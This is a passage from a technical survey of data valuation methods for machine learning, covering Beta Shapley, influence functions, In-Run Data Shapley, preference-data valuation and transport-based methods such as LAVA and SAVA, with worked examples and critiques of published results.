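Kwon and Zou found that this signal-to-noise ratio generally falls as subsets grow. Their noise came from the random choice of the other data points, since they used deterministic models. Beta Shapley, their response, has two parameters that shift the weight between small and large subsets:

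q(k) = (number of subsets of size k) × B(k + β, n − 1 − k + α) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function. The formula is equivalent to drawing w from a distribution with mean β/(α + β), then including each of the other points with probability w. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) calls the resulting distribution of subset sizes beta-binomial. Beta(1, 1) gives the Shapley value. With 200 points, Beta(16, 1) uses subsets of about 12 points on average.

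Kwon and Zou tested these weights with logistic regression on 15 datasets. They used the values to look for flipped labels and, in a separate test, to choose a quarter of the data for training.

| Method | Finding wrong labels (mean F1) | Training on a quarter of the data (mean accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions to a single point only | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
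| Beta(4, 1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| LOO | 0.178 | 0.564 |

Methods that favour large subsets did worse than random selection, which had an accuracy of 0.722. Using only the smallest subsets also did slightly worse than Beta(16, 1), because training often failed on so few points. Shapley did slightly better than the others on the task of removing points one by one from the full dataset.

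The advantage of giving small subsets more weight did not carry over to Wang and Jia's neural networks. On the nine datasets where they could compute Beta Shapley, the mean F1 score for detecting wrong labels was 0.44 for Shapley, 0.42 for Beta(4, 1), 0.39 for Banzhaf and 0.38 for Beta(16, 1). A method that suits one source of noise may therefore not suit another.

Wang, Kang and colleagues studied noise from training itself in *On the Reproducibility of Data Valuation under Learning Stochasticity*. They report that the signal-to-noise ratio is highest on very small subsets, peaking at 15 images or fewer on CIFAR-10. They used this pattern to design a data value called TinyMV and found its rankings more reproducible than those of existing methods.

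Watson and colleagues excluded the smallest subsets because they considered the scores mostly noise, but the signal in small subsets can also be large. Suppose adding an image to 15 others raises accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, with noise of 2 points. In a large dataset, the same image might add 0.01 points, with noise of 0.3. The small subset is noisier, but measuring the effect to the same relative precision takes about 1/56 as many runs.

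### Whether small subsets measure the right thing

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 15 images average only 1.5 per class. An image that helps a model tell a ship from a frog with so little data may add nothing once the model has seen thousands of ships. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) studies how each example's contribution changes with the size of the dataset. Some points help in small datasets but soon lose their value as the dataset grows, while others become relatively more valuable.

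For example, suppose point X adds 0.1/k to the accuracy of a model trained on k other points, and Y adds 0.01/√k. At k = 15, X adds about two and a half times as much as Y. At k = 10,000, it adds a tenth as much. More seeds would make the ranking at k = 15 more precise, but it would still be wrong for someone training on 10,000 points.

Favouring small subsets also makes the values depend more on how the learning algorithm handles them. Diehl and Wilson demonstrated this problem for Shapley values. They didn't test Beta Shapley, but its weights suggest it would be even more sensitive. With 200 points, Beta(16, 1) puts about 32% of its weight on subsets of fewer than five points, compared with 2.5% for the Shapley value. For subsets of fewer than 20 points, the figures are about 80% and 10%.

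How much this matters depends on how the values will be used. A wrong label is wrong in a dataset of any size, so measuring contributions to small subsets is a reasonable way to find one, provided the model can learn something from them. Someone buying data to add to a large training set needs contributions measured near that size, where the noise is hardest to overcome. Banzhaf values are a compromise, since they mostly measure contributions to about half the data. At that size the learning algorithm usually works as intended, but near-copies of other examples may get almost no credit.

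## Estimating values without retraining

Even semivalues that are robust to noise require scores from many trained models. Some methods instead train the model once and use its gradients to estimate each example's contribution. The gradient of an example's loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, so the gradient shows how each example influences the parameters.

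### Influence functions

An influence function estimates a LOO value from the finished model. If the score is the negative of the loss on a test example, the estimate is

LOO(i) ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(i)

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ(i) is the gradient of the loss on example i, and ∇ℓ(test) is the gradient of the test loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

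The formula follows from the fact that the training gradients average to zero at a minimum. Removing example i subtracts its share from this average, leaving a gradient of −(1/n)·∇ℓ(i). The parameters must move until the gradient is zero again. Near the minimum, a small move changes the gradient by H times the move, so the required move is (1/n)·H⁻¹·∇ℓ(i). Multiplying it by the gradient of the test loss gives the rise in that loss, which is the LOO value.

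This reasoning assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that removing one example changes little. The line through the origin fitted earlier to the outcomes 1, 2 and 6 meets the first two assumptions but not the third. Its slope is 1.64 with all three points and exactly 1 without the last. The influence function predicts 1.41 because, unlike the exact formula, it doesn't divide the change by one minus the point's leverage, which here equals 5/14. In a regression with 1,000 records and 10 variables, the average leverage is only 0.01, so the error in the predicted change is usually about 1%.

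Neural networks violate the first two assumptions. Their loss functions have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. People use the final parameters anyway and add a small damping value λ to the diagonal of H. Otherwise H may have no inverse, or the inverse may give huge values in directions where the loss is almost flat. The score also has to be smooth, which rules out accuracy, since a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every prediction the same.

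The Hessian is too large to store. For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Practical methods approximate it, for example with much smaller matrices for each layer. Researchers have used such approximations on language models with 52 billion parameters.

### Following the path of training

Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through each training update, so it doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum or training to have finished. If the example is in a batch of B examples at a step with learning rate η, removing it shifts the parameters by (η/B)·∇ℓ(i). Each later step multiplies this shift by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix and H is now the Hessian for that step's batch. Adding up the resulting shifts from every step that used the example gives the estimated change in the final model.

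Because of this multiplication, later training can erase an example's effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred further steps shrink a shift to almost nothing in a direction with curvature 1, but by only about 1% in a direction with curvature 0.001.

The usual way to calculate this shift requires storing the parameters from every training step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no exact application to a network with more than 300,000 parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid the storage by updating the estimated shift during training, but their method needs a separate running estimate for each example.

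Bae and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a handful of saved models, six in most of their experiments. For a segment of K steps, SOURCE replaces the influence function's 1/σ, in a direction with curvature σ, with

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

The table shows the difference for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

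| Curvature σ | Influence function, 1/σ | SOURCE | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.9 |

The undamped influence function treats training in the flattest direction as complete, although it has barely begun. Damping largely corrects this, and SOURCE gives a reason to set the damping to 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the loss has many minima. This may explain why influence functions often work for neural networks despite the assumptions in their usual derivation.

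Bae and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. Using a single trained model, SOURCE made more accurate predictions than influence functions and the other methods on regression, image, text and language-modelling tasks. Its advantage was clearest when training stopped after three passes over the data, or when the network trained on one dataset and then on another, because influence functions cannot separate the two stages. SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function when it uses six saved models.

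However, every method was much less accurate when the test removed only one example. Noise in the retrained models could explain much of this drop. The results support using these methods to predict the effect of removing groups of examples, but they are weaker evidence that each example's value is right.

### Each training step as a small game

Influence functions and SOURCE estimate LOO-type effects. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which calculates a kind of Shapley value during training. It treats each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that step's batch.

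Let w be the parameters before the step, g(j) the gradient for example j, and η the learning rate. The utility of a subset S of the batch is how much the validation loss would fall if only the examples in S contributed to the update:

U(S) = loss(w) − loss(w − η · the sum of g(j) over S)

(Wang and colleagues define the utility as the change in loss, which makes helpful examples negative. The signs here are reversed so that a positive value means the example helped.)

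A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, and a training run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. But one step usually changes the parameters very little, so a first-order Taylor expansion can approximate the change in loss. With g(val) for the gradient of the validation loss,

U(S) ≈ η · the sum of g(val)·g(j) over S

Each example now adds the same amount to every subset. Its marginal contribution is always η·g(val)·g(i), so the average of its marginal contributions is too:

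value of i in this step = η · g(val)·g(i)

An example has a positive value if its gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient, because the update then lowers both the example's loss and the validation loss. Since Shapley values are linear, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values at the steps that used it.

The approximation removes all interaction between examples, so LOO, Banzhaf and every other semivalue give an example the same value for a step, even though their different subset weights made a large difference under retraining. The sum also equals an idealised version of TracIn, a 2020 attribution method that was not derived from Shapley values.

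A second-order expansion brings some interaction back. It includes the curvature of the validation loss, with Hessian H, and subtracts a term from each value:

value of i in this step = η · g(val)·g(i) − (η²/2) · g(i)ᵀ H · (the sum of g(j) over the batch)

The new term comes from pairs of examples. The Shapley value splits each pair's contribution equally between the two examples, as in the game where every pair of players earns a fixed amount.

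For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w = 0, a validation loss of (w − 1)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. A batch contains two identical examples with gradients of −1, which push w towards 1, and a third with a gradient of 0.5, which pushes it away. The first-order values are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.05, a total of 0.15. The actual step moves w to 0.15 and lowers the loss by 0.13875. The second-order values are 0.0925, 0.0925 and −0.04625, which add up to exactly 0.13875 because the loss is quadratic.

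Wang and colleagues point out that the second-order term lowers the values of similar examples. Here, a copy lowers an example's value only slightly, from 0.0975 to 0.0925, whereas the copy of B in the three-point dataset more than halved B's Shapley value. The term covers only examples in the same batch, so a copy in a later batch doesn't affect the earlier example's value.

### The cost and results on GPT-2

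Calculating a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with what they call a "ghost dot-product". In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the error signal b that training sends back through the network. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore

(a₁·a₂) × (b₁·b₂)

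For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes two dot products of length 1,000 instead of one of length a million. Ordinary training already computes both vectors for each training example, so the only extra step is to include the validation example in the same backward pass.

In tests on GPT-2 Small, computing first-order values during training added almost no time, while computing second-order values roughly doubled the training time. The first-order formula was usually within 10% of a step's actual change in loss, and the second-order formula was within 4%.

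They then used the method on the Pile, a large text collection, with its copyrighted parts removed. About 16% of the passages in a sample of 10 billion tokens had negative second-order values. A new model trained without those passages reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. But getting the values requires a complete training run, so the saving helps only those who plan to train again. Using an influence function to choose which passages to remove also sped up training, though slightly less.

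In another test, Wang and colleagues checked whether a rewritten text could be traced to its source. They had GPT-4 rewrite a training passage in several ways, then ranked about 320,000 training passages by their value for predicting each new version. The table gives the average rank of the original passage. BM25 is a search method that compares words.

| New version | In-run, first order | Influence function | BM25 |
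| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partly identical, or lightly paraphrased | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavily paraphrased | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Different text on a similar topic | 146 | 292 | 20,917 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that creators may deserve royalties even when a generated text doesn't resemble their work. The test shows that the values respond to more than shared wording. But a high rank is little guide to how much a creator should be paid, and thousands of other passages on the same topic may have contributed nearly as much.

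Values also changed during training. For a mathematical validation text, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then had a negative total value that later approached zero. Papers from the arXiv repository contributed far more value than their share of the data would suggest. A method that uses only the final model would not detect these changes.

### One model or the learning algorithm

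Retraining-based Shapley values measure how much an example helps a learning algorithm on average, over many subsets and, ideally, many seeds, whereas in-run values describe how one model reached its final loss. Wang and colleagues argue for their in-run method on the grounds that people usually care about the model they are going to deploy.

To see the difference, suppose the validation loss is again (w − 1)²/2 and the model trains on two identical examples, one per step, each with that same function as its training loss. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405 after the first step and to 0.328 after the second. Removing an example means skipping its step.

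| Method | First example | Second example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOO, by retraining | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Influence function at the end of training | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| Unrolled differentiation | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Shapley, by retraining | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| In-run Shapley, with the exact change in loss | 0.095 | 0.077 |

The influence function's estimate is far too high because training is still far from the minimum, while unrolled differentiation comes close to the leave-one-out value. In-run Shapley assigns the first example a higher value because the loss was falling faster when the model trained on it. Reversing the order of the two examples would swap their values.

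The in-run values add up to the total fall in loss, 0.172, as the efficiency axiom requires. But removing the first example, whose in-run value is 0.095, would have raised the final loss by only 0.077, because the model would then have taken its first step on the second example. In-run values treat each step's starting parameters as fixed, even though removing an earlier example would have changed them. Unlike unrolled differentiation, they also don't subtract effects that later training erased.

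In-run values, like any values tied to one training run, are better suited to an engineer's investigation than to setting payments, because two people who supplied the same record could get different amounts depending on which batches their records landed in. Averaging the values over several runs would reduce this effect of luck but require more training. SOURCE can use saved models from a single run to estimate a record's average effect over different batch orders.

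In-run values contain no sampling noise, which Wang and colleagues consider an advantage over retraining. But training with a new seed would still change the batches and the parameters, and therefore the values.

Retraining also works for algorithms that don't learn by gradient steps, such as nearest neighbours, and requires no changes to the training code. In-run values need the validation data before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) describes as a key limitation. Wang and colleagues suggest saving intermediate models to approximate the values later for new validation data.

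### The optimiser and the learning rate

The formula above assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the gradients directly. Most language models train with Adam, which averages gradients over recent steps and scales each parameter's update by the typical size of its past gradients. An example with a large gradient in one parameter may therefore move that parameter very little.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values by retraining the same model with each of two optimisers, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. They conclude that data values depend fundamentally on the optimiser, but this figure is weak evidence by itself. Wang and Jia's Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 between runs of the same algorithm, so noise alone could explain a result this low.

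In a more direct test, Ding and colleagues calculated how much each example changed the loss in single steps of one Adam run, then compared these changes with the values from the formulas. The correlation was 0.84 for the SGD formula and 0.999 for their Adam version. The mismatch therefore matters, but much less than the figure of 0.06 suggests. The 0.999 correlation covers only the immediate effect of a step. An example can also affect later updates through Adam's running averages, and retraining without the example would include those effects.

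Their method is nearly as fast as ordinary training. On GPT-2 Small, it processed 88 examples per second, compared with 92 for Adam alone, and used almost no extra memory.

Ding and colleagues also removed the lowest-valued examples from 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained a small language model to classify the sentences by sentiment. With Adam, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points higher than after removing the same number at random. With SGD, the gain was 2.6 to 5.2 points. They take SGD's lower overall accuracy as a sign that values don't transfer between optimisers, but they always retrained with the optimiser the values were calculated for, so the experiment didn't test transfer.

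In their version of the rewritten-text test, the SGD formula ranked an original partly identical to its rewrite 166th out of about 1,000 on average, while the Adam formula ranked it third or fourth. Wang and colleagues also used the SGD formula as a stand-in for Adam, but in their test it ranked such originals first among 320,000. The two experiments must differ in something besides the optimiser, perhaps the model, the amount of training or the implementation.

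The learning rate multiplies every first-order value, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. An example used when the rate is 0.001 therefore gets ten times as much credit as one with the same gradients used when the rate is 0.0001. This correctly describes how far each example moved the model, but the difference comes from the learning rate schedule rather than the data.

### Settings of the estimators themselves

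Avoiding retraining introduces further choices, such as the amount of damping. Many methods also compress gradients by projecting them onto fewer dimensions, and users must choose how many. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied such settings in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* for influence functions, TracIn and two methods that compress gradients, TRAK and LoGra. They used models for handwritten digits, photos and Wikipedia text, and measured how well each method predicted the results of retraining on 50 random subsets.

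Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For example, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the accuracy score of one version of influence functions. The best settings also varied between tasks. Gradients from the fifth pass over the data worked best for the digit model but poorly for the photo model. Later gradients were sometimes worse than earlier ones.

The settings also affected each other. With enough damping, TRAK performed better with 8,192 gradient dimensions than with fewer. At low damping it performed badly with 8,192, so keeping more dimensions had appeared to make it worse, even though more dimensions preserve more information.

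Choosing settings by accuracy requires retraining models, which these methods are meant to avoid. The same study therefore derives a way to choose the damping from gradients alone, and it worked well across several methods and datasets. The experiments did not include Data Shapley methods because they require so much computation. First-order in-run values have no damping to set, but they depend on the validation data and the training settings.

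### Shapley values for fine-tuning data

An early approach for language models replaced the model with a simpler one. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) trains a linear classifier on the language model's internal representations and estimates Shapley values for that classifier from samples of the data. This is equivalent to freezing the language model and training only its last layer. Like other proxy methods, it can miss how an example would have changed the rest of the network. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including asking a language model to estimate an example's value.

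*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full language model but trains it only once per data source. It then combines the outputs of these models to predict what a model trained on several sources would do, an approach related to "language model arithmetic". The method applies to preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

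The method depends on a property of certain training objectives, including direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO). These objectives reward the model for raising the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, relative to a reference model, which is usually the model before training. If training reaches the exact optimum, a data source multiplies the odds between two responses by the same factor whatever the reference was.

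Suppose the original model gives response X twice the probability of response Y. After training on source 1 alone, X is eight times as likely, so this source multiplies the odds by 4. After training on source 2 alone, the two are equally likely, so this source multiplies the odds by 1/2. Training on one source and then the other, with the reference updated in between, gives odds of 2 × 4 × 1/2 = 4 in either order. In logarithms, the factors become additions:

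score of S = log p(original) + the sum over S of [log p(source i) − log p(original)]

Here p is the probability that a model gives to a fixed response. The score of a set of sources S equals the true log-probability plus an amount that is the same for every response to a prompt, so it ranks the responses correctly.

Computing exact Shapley values for nine sources normally takes 511 training runs, but this method takes nine. It still has to score all 512 subsets, though scoring a subset takes far less computation than training on it. Someone with many more sources could combine the method with permutation sampling.

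Real training doesn't reach an exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested the prediction on four language models and nine sources from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They trained models one source at a time on sets of three, six and nine sources. The predicted and actual preference scores never differed by more than twice the difference between repeated trainings with different seeds. Changing the order of the sources also changed the scores by no more than this. The approximation is about as good as can be expected given the noise in training, though errors of this size could still reorder sources whose values are close.

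They then used each subset's scores to choose among a fixed set of responses, and measured the results with three reward models, which rate the quality of responses. The sources' Shapley values were broadly similar under all three. Most sources derived from FLAN, a collection of instruction data, had values near zero. Two sources of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, had values distinct from those of the other sources under one of the reward models.

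The method reduces computation only for objectives with the required form. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, lacks this form because it doesn't multiply the odds by a fixed factor for each source. The method also can't generate new text from a combined model, so the utility must depend on scores for existing responses.

The method is also limited to valuing sources for training in sequence, while developers often mix all their data. If two sources are identical, training on them in sequence applies the same factor twice. In the example above, a copy of source 1 would raise the odds from 8 to 32. Training to the optimum on the mixed data would leave the odds at 8, because the copy adds no new preferences. The Shapley values for the two procedures could therefore differ considerably when sources overlap.

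### Larger models

Storing gradients becomes the main obstacle for larger models. At two bytes per number, the gradients of 10,000 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters would fill about 140 terabytes. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this storage by using only the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each possible next token. Its method, RISE, handled models of up to 32 billion parameters.

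For each token, the output layer's gradient is the product of the prediction error and the final internal state. RISE can calculate both without sending errors back through the network, then compresses them. Its stored data took as little as 1/112 of the space an earlier method needed. In one experiment, further training on text chosen by RISE produced better models than further training on text chosen by the alternatives.

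Ran and colleagues justify using one layer by showing that its gradients are much larger than the average layer's, with a squared size up to 28 times as large. But large gradients don't guarantee accurate values. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that examples' effects in the last layer can be large and cancel out, and that the choice of layer can distort attribution scores. RISE also drops the Hessian, so its scores measure similarity between gradients rather than estimating LOO or Shapley values.

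Checking estimates for single examples is still practical only on much smaller models, such as GPT-2, where Li and colleagues needed 2,550 runs to test 50 passages. The same test would take too much compute on a model with 32 billion parameters, so at that scale researchers test whether the chosen data are useful, not whether each value is correct.

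## Valuing data without a learning algorithm

The gradient methods in the previous section still need one trained model. LAVA, Just and colleagues' method, never trains the model that will use the data. It replaces that model's score with a distance between the training data and a clean validation set, and values each training example by how it affects this distance.

### Moving mass between two datasets

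The distance comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving mass from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. *DUPRE* traces the problem to Gaspard Monge, an 18th-century French mathematician who wanted the most efficient way to move soil.

In the three-point example, we can picture the training points A, B and C as piles of soil at 0, 4 and 10, and the four validation points as holes at 0.5, 1, 3 and 8. Each pile contains 4 shovelfuls and each hole holds 3, so the points within a dataset count equally. If moving a shovelful costs the distance it travels, this is a cheapest plan:

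| Pile | To 0.5 | To 1 | To 3 | To 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, at 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, at 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C, at 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The total cost is 23.5 for 12 shovelfuls, or about 1.96 each. This average is the Wasserstein distance between the two datasets.

So far the labels play no part. LAVA includes them in the cost of moving mass from a training example with features x and label y to a validation example with features x′ and label y′:

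cost = distance(x, x′) + c · W(y, y′)

W(y, y′) is itself a transport distance, from the training examples labelled y to the validation examples labelled y′, and c sets its weight. This defines a distance between labels even though they are only names. If photos of cats look more like photos of dogs than like photos of trucks, "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck".

In the example, the distance from the positive training points to the positive validation points is 1.5, and their distance to the negative validation points is 6.25. With c = 1, moving a shovelful from B to the positive point at 3 costs 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and moving it to the negative point at 1 costs 3 + 6.25 = 9.25. The plan in the table still minimizes the cost, but the average cost rises to 4. Half the validation points are negative but only a third of the training points are, so some soil has to go from a positive pile to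 a negative hole.

### A value for every point from one solution

Solving the transport problem also produces a number f(i) for each training point, called its dual variable. The difference between two points' dual variables is the change in total cost from moving a small amount of mass from one to the other. Here the dual variables are 1.75 for A, 9.25 for B and 15.25 for C. Moving one shovelful from A's pile to C's raises the total cost by 15.25 − 1.75 = 13.5, from 48 to 61.5.

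Only these differences matter, so LAVA compares each point with the average of the others:

value(i) = average of f over the other training points − f(i)

A positive value means that giving the point more weight would bring the two datasets closer. Dividing the value by the number of training points gives the predicted rise in distance if the point were removed.

| Point | LAVA value | Predicted change in distance without it | Actual change, label distances fixed | Actual change, label distances recalculated |
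| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10.5 | +3.5 | +3.75 | +3.75 |
| B | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +1.25 |
| C | −9.75 | −3.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 |

The prediction for C is too large because removing a whole point is a big enough change to alter the optimal transport plan. On photos from CIFAR-10, Just and colleagues found the prediction was exact only for changes of about 5% to 25% of a point's mass, though it stayed fairly accurate for larger changes.

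The last column shows the effect of another approximation. LAVA treats the label distances as fixed, even though they depend on the training data. Without B, the only positive training point is C, which is farther from the positive validation points. The distance therefore rises, although B's negative value predicts a fall.

Solving the exact transport problem is slow for large datasets, so LAVA adds a penalty that spreads each point's mass over many destinations and makes the problem much faster to solve. Just and colleagues gave a formula to recover the exact differences between values from this approximate solution. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024), in *SAVA*, found two mistakes in the formula's derivation. Their corrected formula contains dual variables from the exact problem, so the approximate solution alone does not guarantee the exact ranking.

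In *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) compared LAVA's ranking with one obtained by removing each point and recalculating the distance. Only 60 of the top 100 points were the same. One problem they identify is that the dual variables may not be unique. For example, if the two datasets have the same number of points, the optimal plan can pair their points one to one, and many sets of dual variables then fit equally well.

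Their own method, KAIROS, uses a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Apart from a separate term for labels, a point's value is its average similarity to the validation points minus its average similarity to the other training points. Computing this requires no solver. In the test, 99 of the top 100 points matched, but the test measured effects on a distance, so it doesn't show how well either ranking matches effects on a model's accuracy.

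### A bound on the validation loss

Just and colleagues justify the use of a distance with a bound:

validation loss ≤ training loss + k · ε · distance + an error term

Here k limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and ε limits how fast the model's prediction changes with the features. The error term is small if training and validation examples with similar features rarely have different labels.

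The first assumption, a finite ε, fails for a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose prediction jumps at the boundary. A smooth model satisfies it, but the bound may then be too loose to be useful. In the three-point example, a model with no error on the validation points at 1 (negative) and 3 (positive) must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2, so ε is at least 1/2. If the loss is the absolute error, k is 1 and the middle term is at least 1/2 × 4 = 2. The absolute error cannot exceed 1 here, so the bound is uninformative.

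Large neural networks have a similar problem. Just and colleagues point out that a flexible enough model has a small training loss. But if a mislabelled example has correctly labelled neighbours, a network can fit them all only by changing its predictions abruptly, which makes ε large.

The assumption about labels is more plausible when the classes are well separated. Just and colleagues argue that it should usually hold, because the optimal plan mostly pairs examples with the same label. It is less plausible for medical records, where two patients with nearly identical records can have different diagnoses. It can also fail when the label proportions differ, as in the three-point example, where two of the 12 shovelfuls go from a positive point to a negative one.

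The distance also has some experimental support. Just and colleagues mislabeled between 0% and 15% of the photos in three datasets and trained a network on each version. Accuracy fell as the distance grew. This is good evidence that the distance responds to wrong labels, but weaker evidence that it can be used to predict which of two clean datasets would train a better model.

Even a tight bound would not measure each point's contribution to performance, because removing a point can lower the bound while raising the loss. For example, B has a negative LAVA value, yet removing it reduces the one-nearest-neighbour model's accuracy from 1 to 0.75. LAVA values always add up to zero, however good the dataset is, so they cannot be used to divide a model's earnings without a further rule.

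### Searching for bad examples

Just and colleagues mainly used LAVA to search for bad data. They corrupted part of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos, kept 10,000 clean photos for validation, and inspected the training photos from lowest value to highest.

| Corruption | Share of photos | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small square added and label changed to "airplane" (a backdoor attack) | 5% | At least 80% found in the first fifth inspected |
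| A cat blended into photos of frogs, labels unchanged (a poisoning attack) | 0.1% | 80% found in the first 11,000 |
| Strong random noise in the image | 25% | All found in the first 15,000 |

LAVA also found randomly changed labels faster than the other methods tested, which included influence functions and nearest-neighbour Shapley values. The comparison left out Shapley values estimated by retraining because they would have taken too long to compute. LAVA found irrelevant photos easily only when they looked different from the rest of their class. When deer were mixed into the truck class, 94% of the first 500 photos it flagged were deer, but when cats were mixed into the dog class, 46% were cats.

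On 100,000 larger photos, LAVA took 1 hour 54 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for nearest-neighbour Shapley values and nearly 8 hours for TracIn, which uses gradients saved during training.

Later tests have been less favourable, especially for wrong labels. In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven methods, mainly on tabular data with 1,000 training points. LAVA was by far the best at finding noisy features, but about as good as random values at finding wrong labels. When they removed or added points in order of value and retrained a logistic regression, LAVA did better than random, and Data Shapley did much better. They suggest that LAVA's default transport cost is mostly sensitive to features.

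The weight on the labels matters. When Just and colleagues gave feature distances 100 times their usual weight, LAVA found wrong labels no faster than random inspection. It also did worse when they gave label distances much more weight. In the three-point example, ignoring labels (c = 0) changes B's value from −0.75 to 2.

Zhu and colleagues also found that LAVA was better with noisy features than with wrong labels. On one photo dataset with a fifth of the labels wrong, removing the examples with the lowest LAVA values did not improve the model, but removing those with the lowest KAIROS or nearest-neighbour Shapley values did. LAVA was slightly better than KAIROS at first in finding photos poisoned like the frogs above, but much worse at finding a different backdoor.

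In 2026, *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* compared LAVA with several Shapley and Banzhaf values on 12 datasets. LAVA's results were inconsistent both when the highest-valued points were removed and when they were used for training, while the Shapley and Banzhaf values generally did well. However, the final model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, and most of the Shapley and Banzhaf values were calculated for that kind of model. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of knowing the learning algorithm in advance, whereas LAVA is intended for users who don't know it.

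### Millions of examples

LAVA compares every training example with every validation example, so its memory use grows quickly. A table of distances between two sets of 100,000 examples takes about 74 gigabytes, and a table for two sets of a million takes 7,450 gigabytes.

SAVA, the method of Kessler and colleagues, splits the training and validation sets into batches, typically of 1,024 examples. It solves a small transport problem for each pair of a training batch and a validation batch, which gives a distance between the two batches and provisional values for the training examples. It then solves one more transport problem, with whole batches in place of individual examples. The resulting transport plan determines how much each validation batch counts in a training example's final value.

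Moving whole batches is more restrictive than moving single examples freely, so the batch distance is at least as large as the original and gives a looser bound on the loss. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, SAVA was about as accurate as LAVA where both could run, but LAVA ran out of memory on the full 50,000 photos with a 12-gigabyte graphics card. SAVA took about as long as LAVA when it calculated the label distances once and reused them for every batch.

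Kessler and colleagues then valued the data in Clothing1M, which contains over a million web photos with unreliable labels. A classifier trained on all the photos had an accuracy of 67.6%. Removing photos according to their SAVA values raised accuracy to as much as 70.0%, slightly more than other selection methods achieved.

But SAVA's features came from a network trained on 47,570 additional photos with clean labels. The final classifiers did not train on these photos, so the experiment doesn't show how much SAVA would help if they did.

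### Volume and untrained networks

Another approach values a dataset by its diversity. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) explains that a dataset's "volume" comes from the determinant of XᵀX, where X is a table with one row per example and one column per feature. Two examples with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while two copies of (1, 0) give 0 because they both point in the same direction.

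The plain determinant rewards copies, which the method is meant to avoid. Adding a copy of (1, 0) to the first pair raises the determinant from 1 to 2, so the method needs an adjustment for repeated examples.

Volume uses no learning algorithm, labels or validation data, so it cannot detect a wrong label. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Shapley values based on volume were about as good as random values on all four tasks. A dataset may also be diverse in ways that are useless to the buyer, and noise can make it look more diverse.

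DAVINZ uses much more of the learning algorithm. It takes an untrained neural network and calculates its neural tangent kernel, which describes how training would begin to change the network's predictions. According to *FrameScope* (2026), the score combines a kernel-based estimate of how well the network would generalise with a distance between the dataset and the target data. The score requires no training but still depends on the network's design and starting weights, which is why Zhu and colleagues classify DAVINZ as a model-based method.

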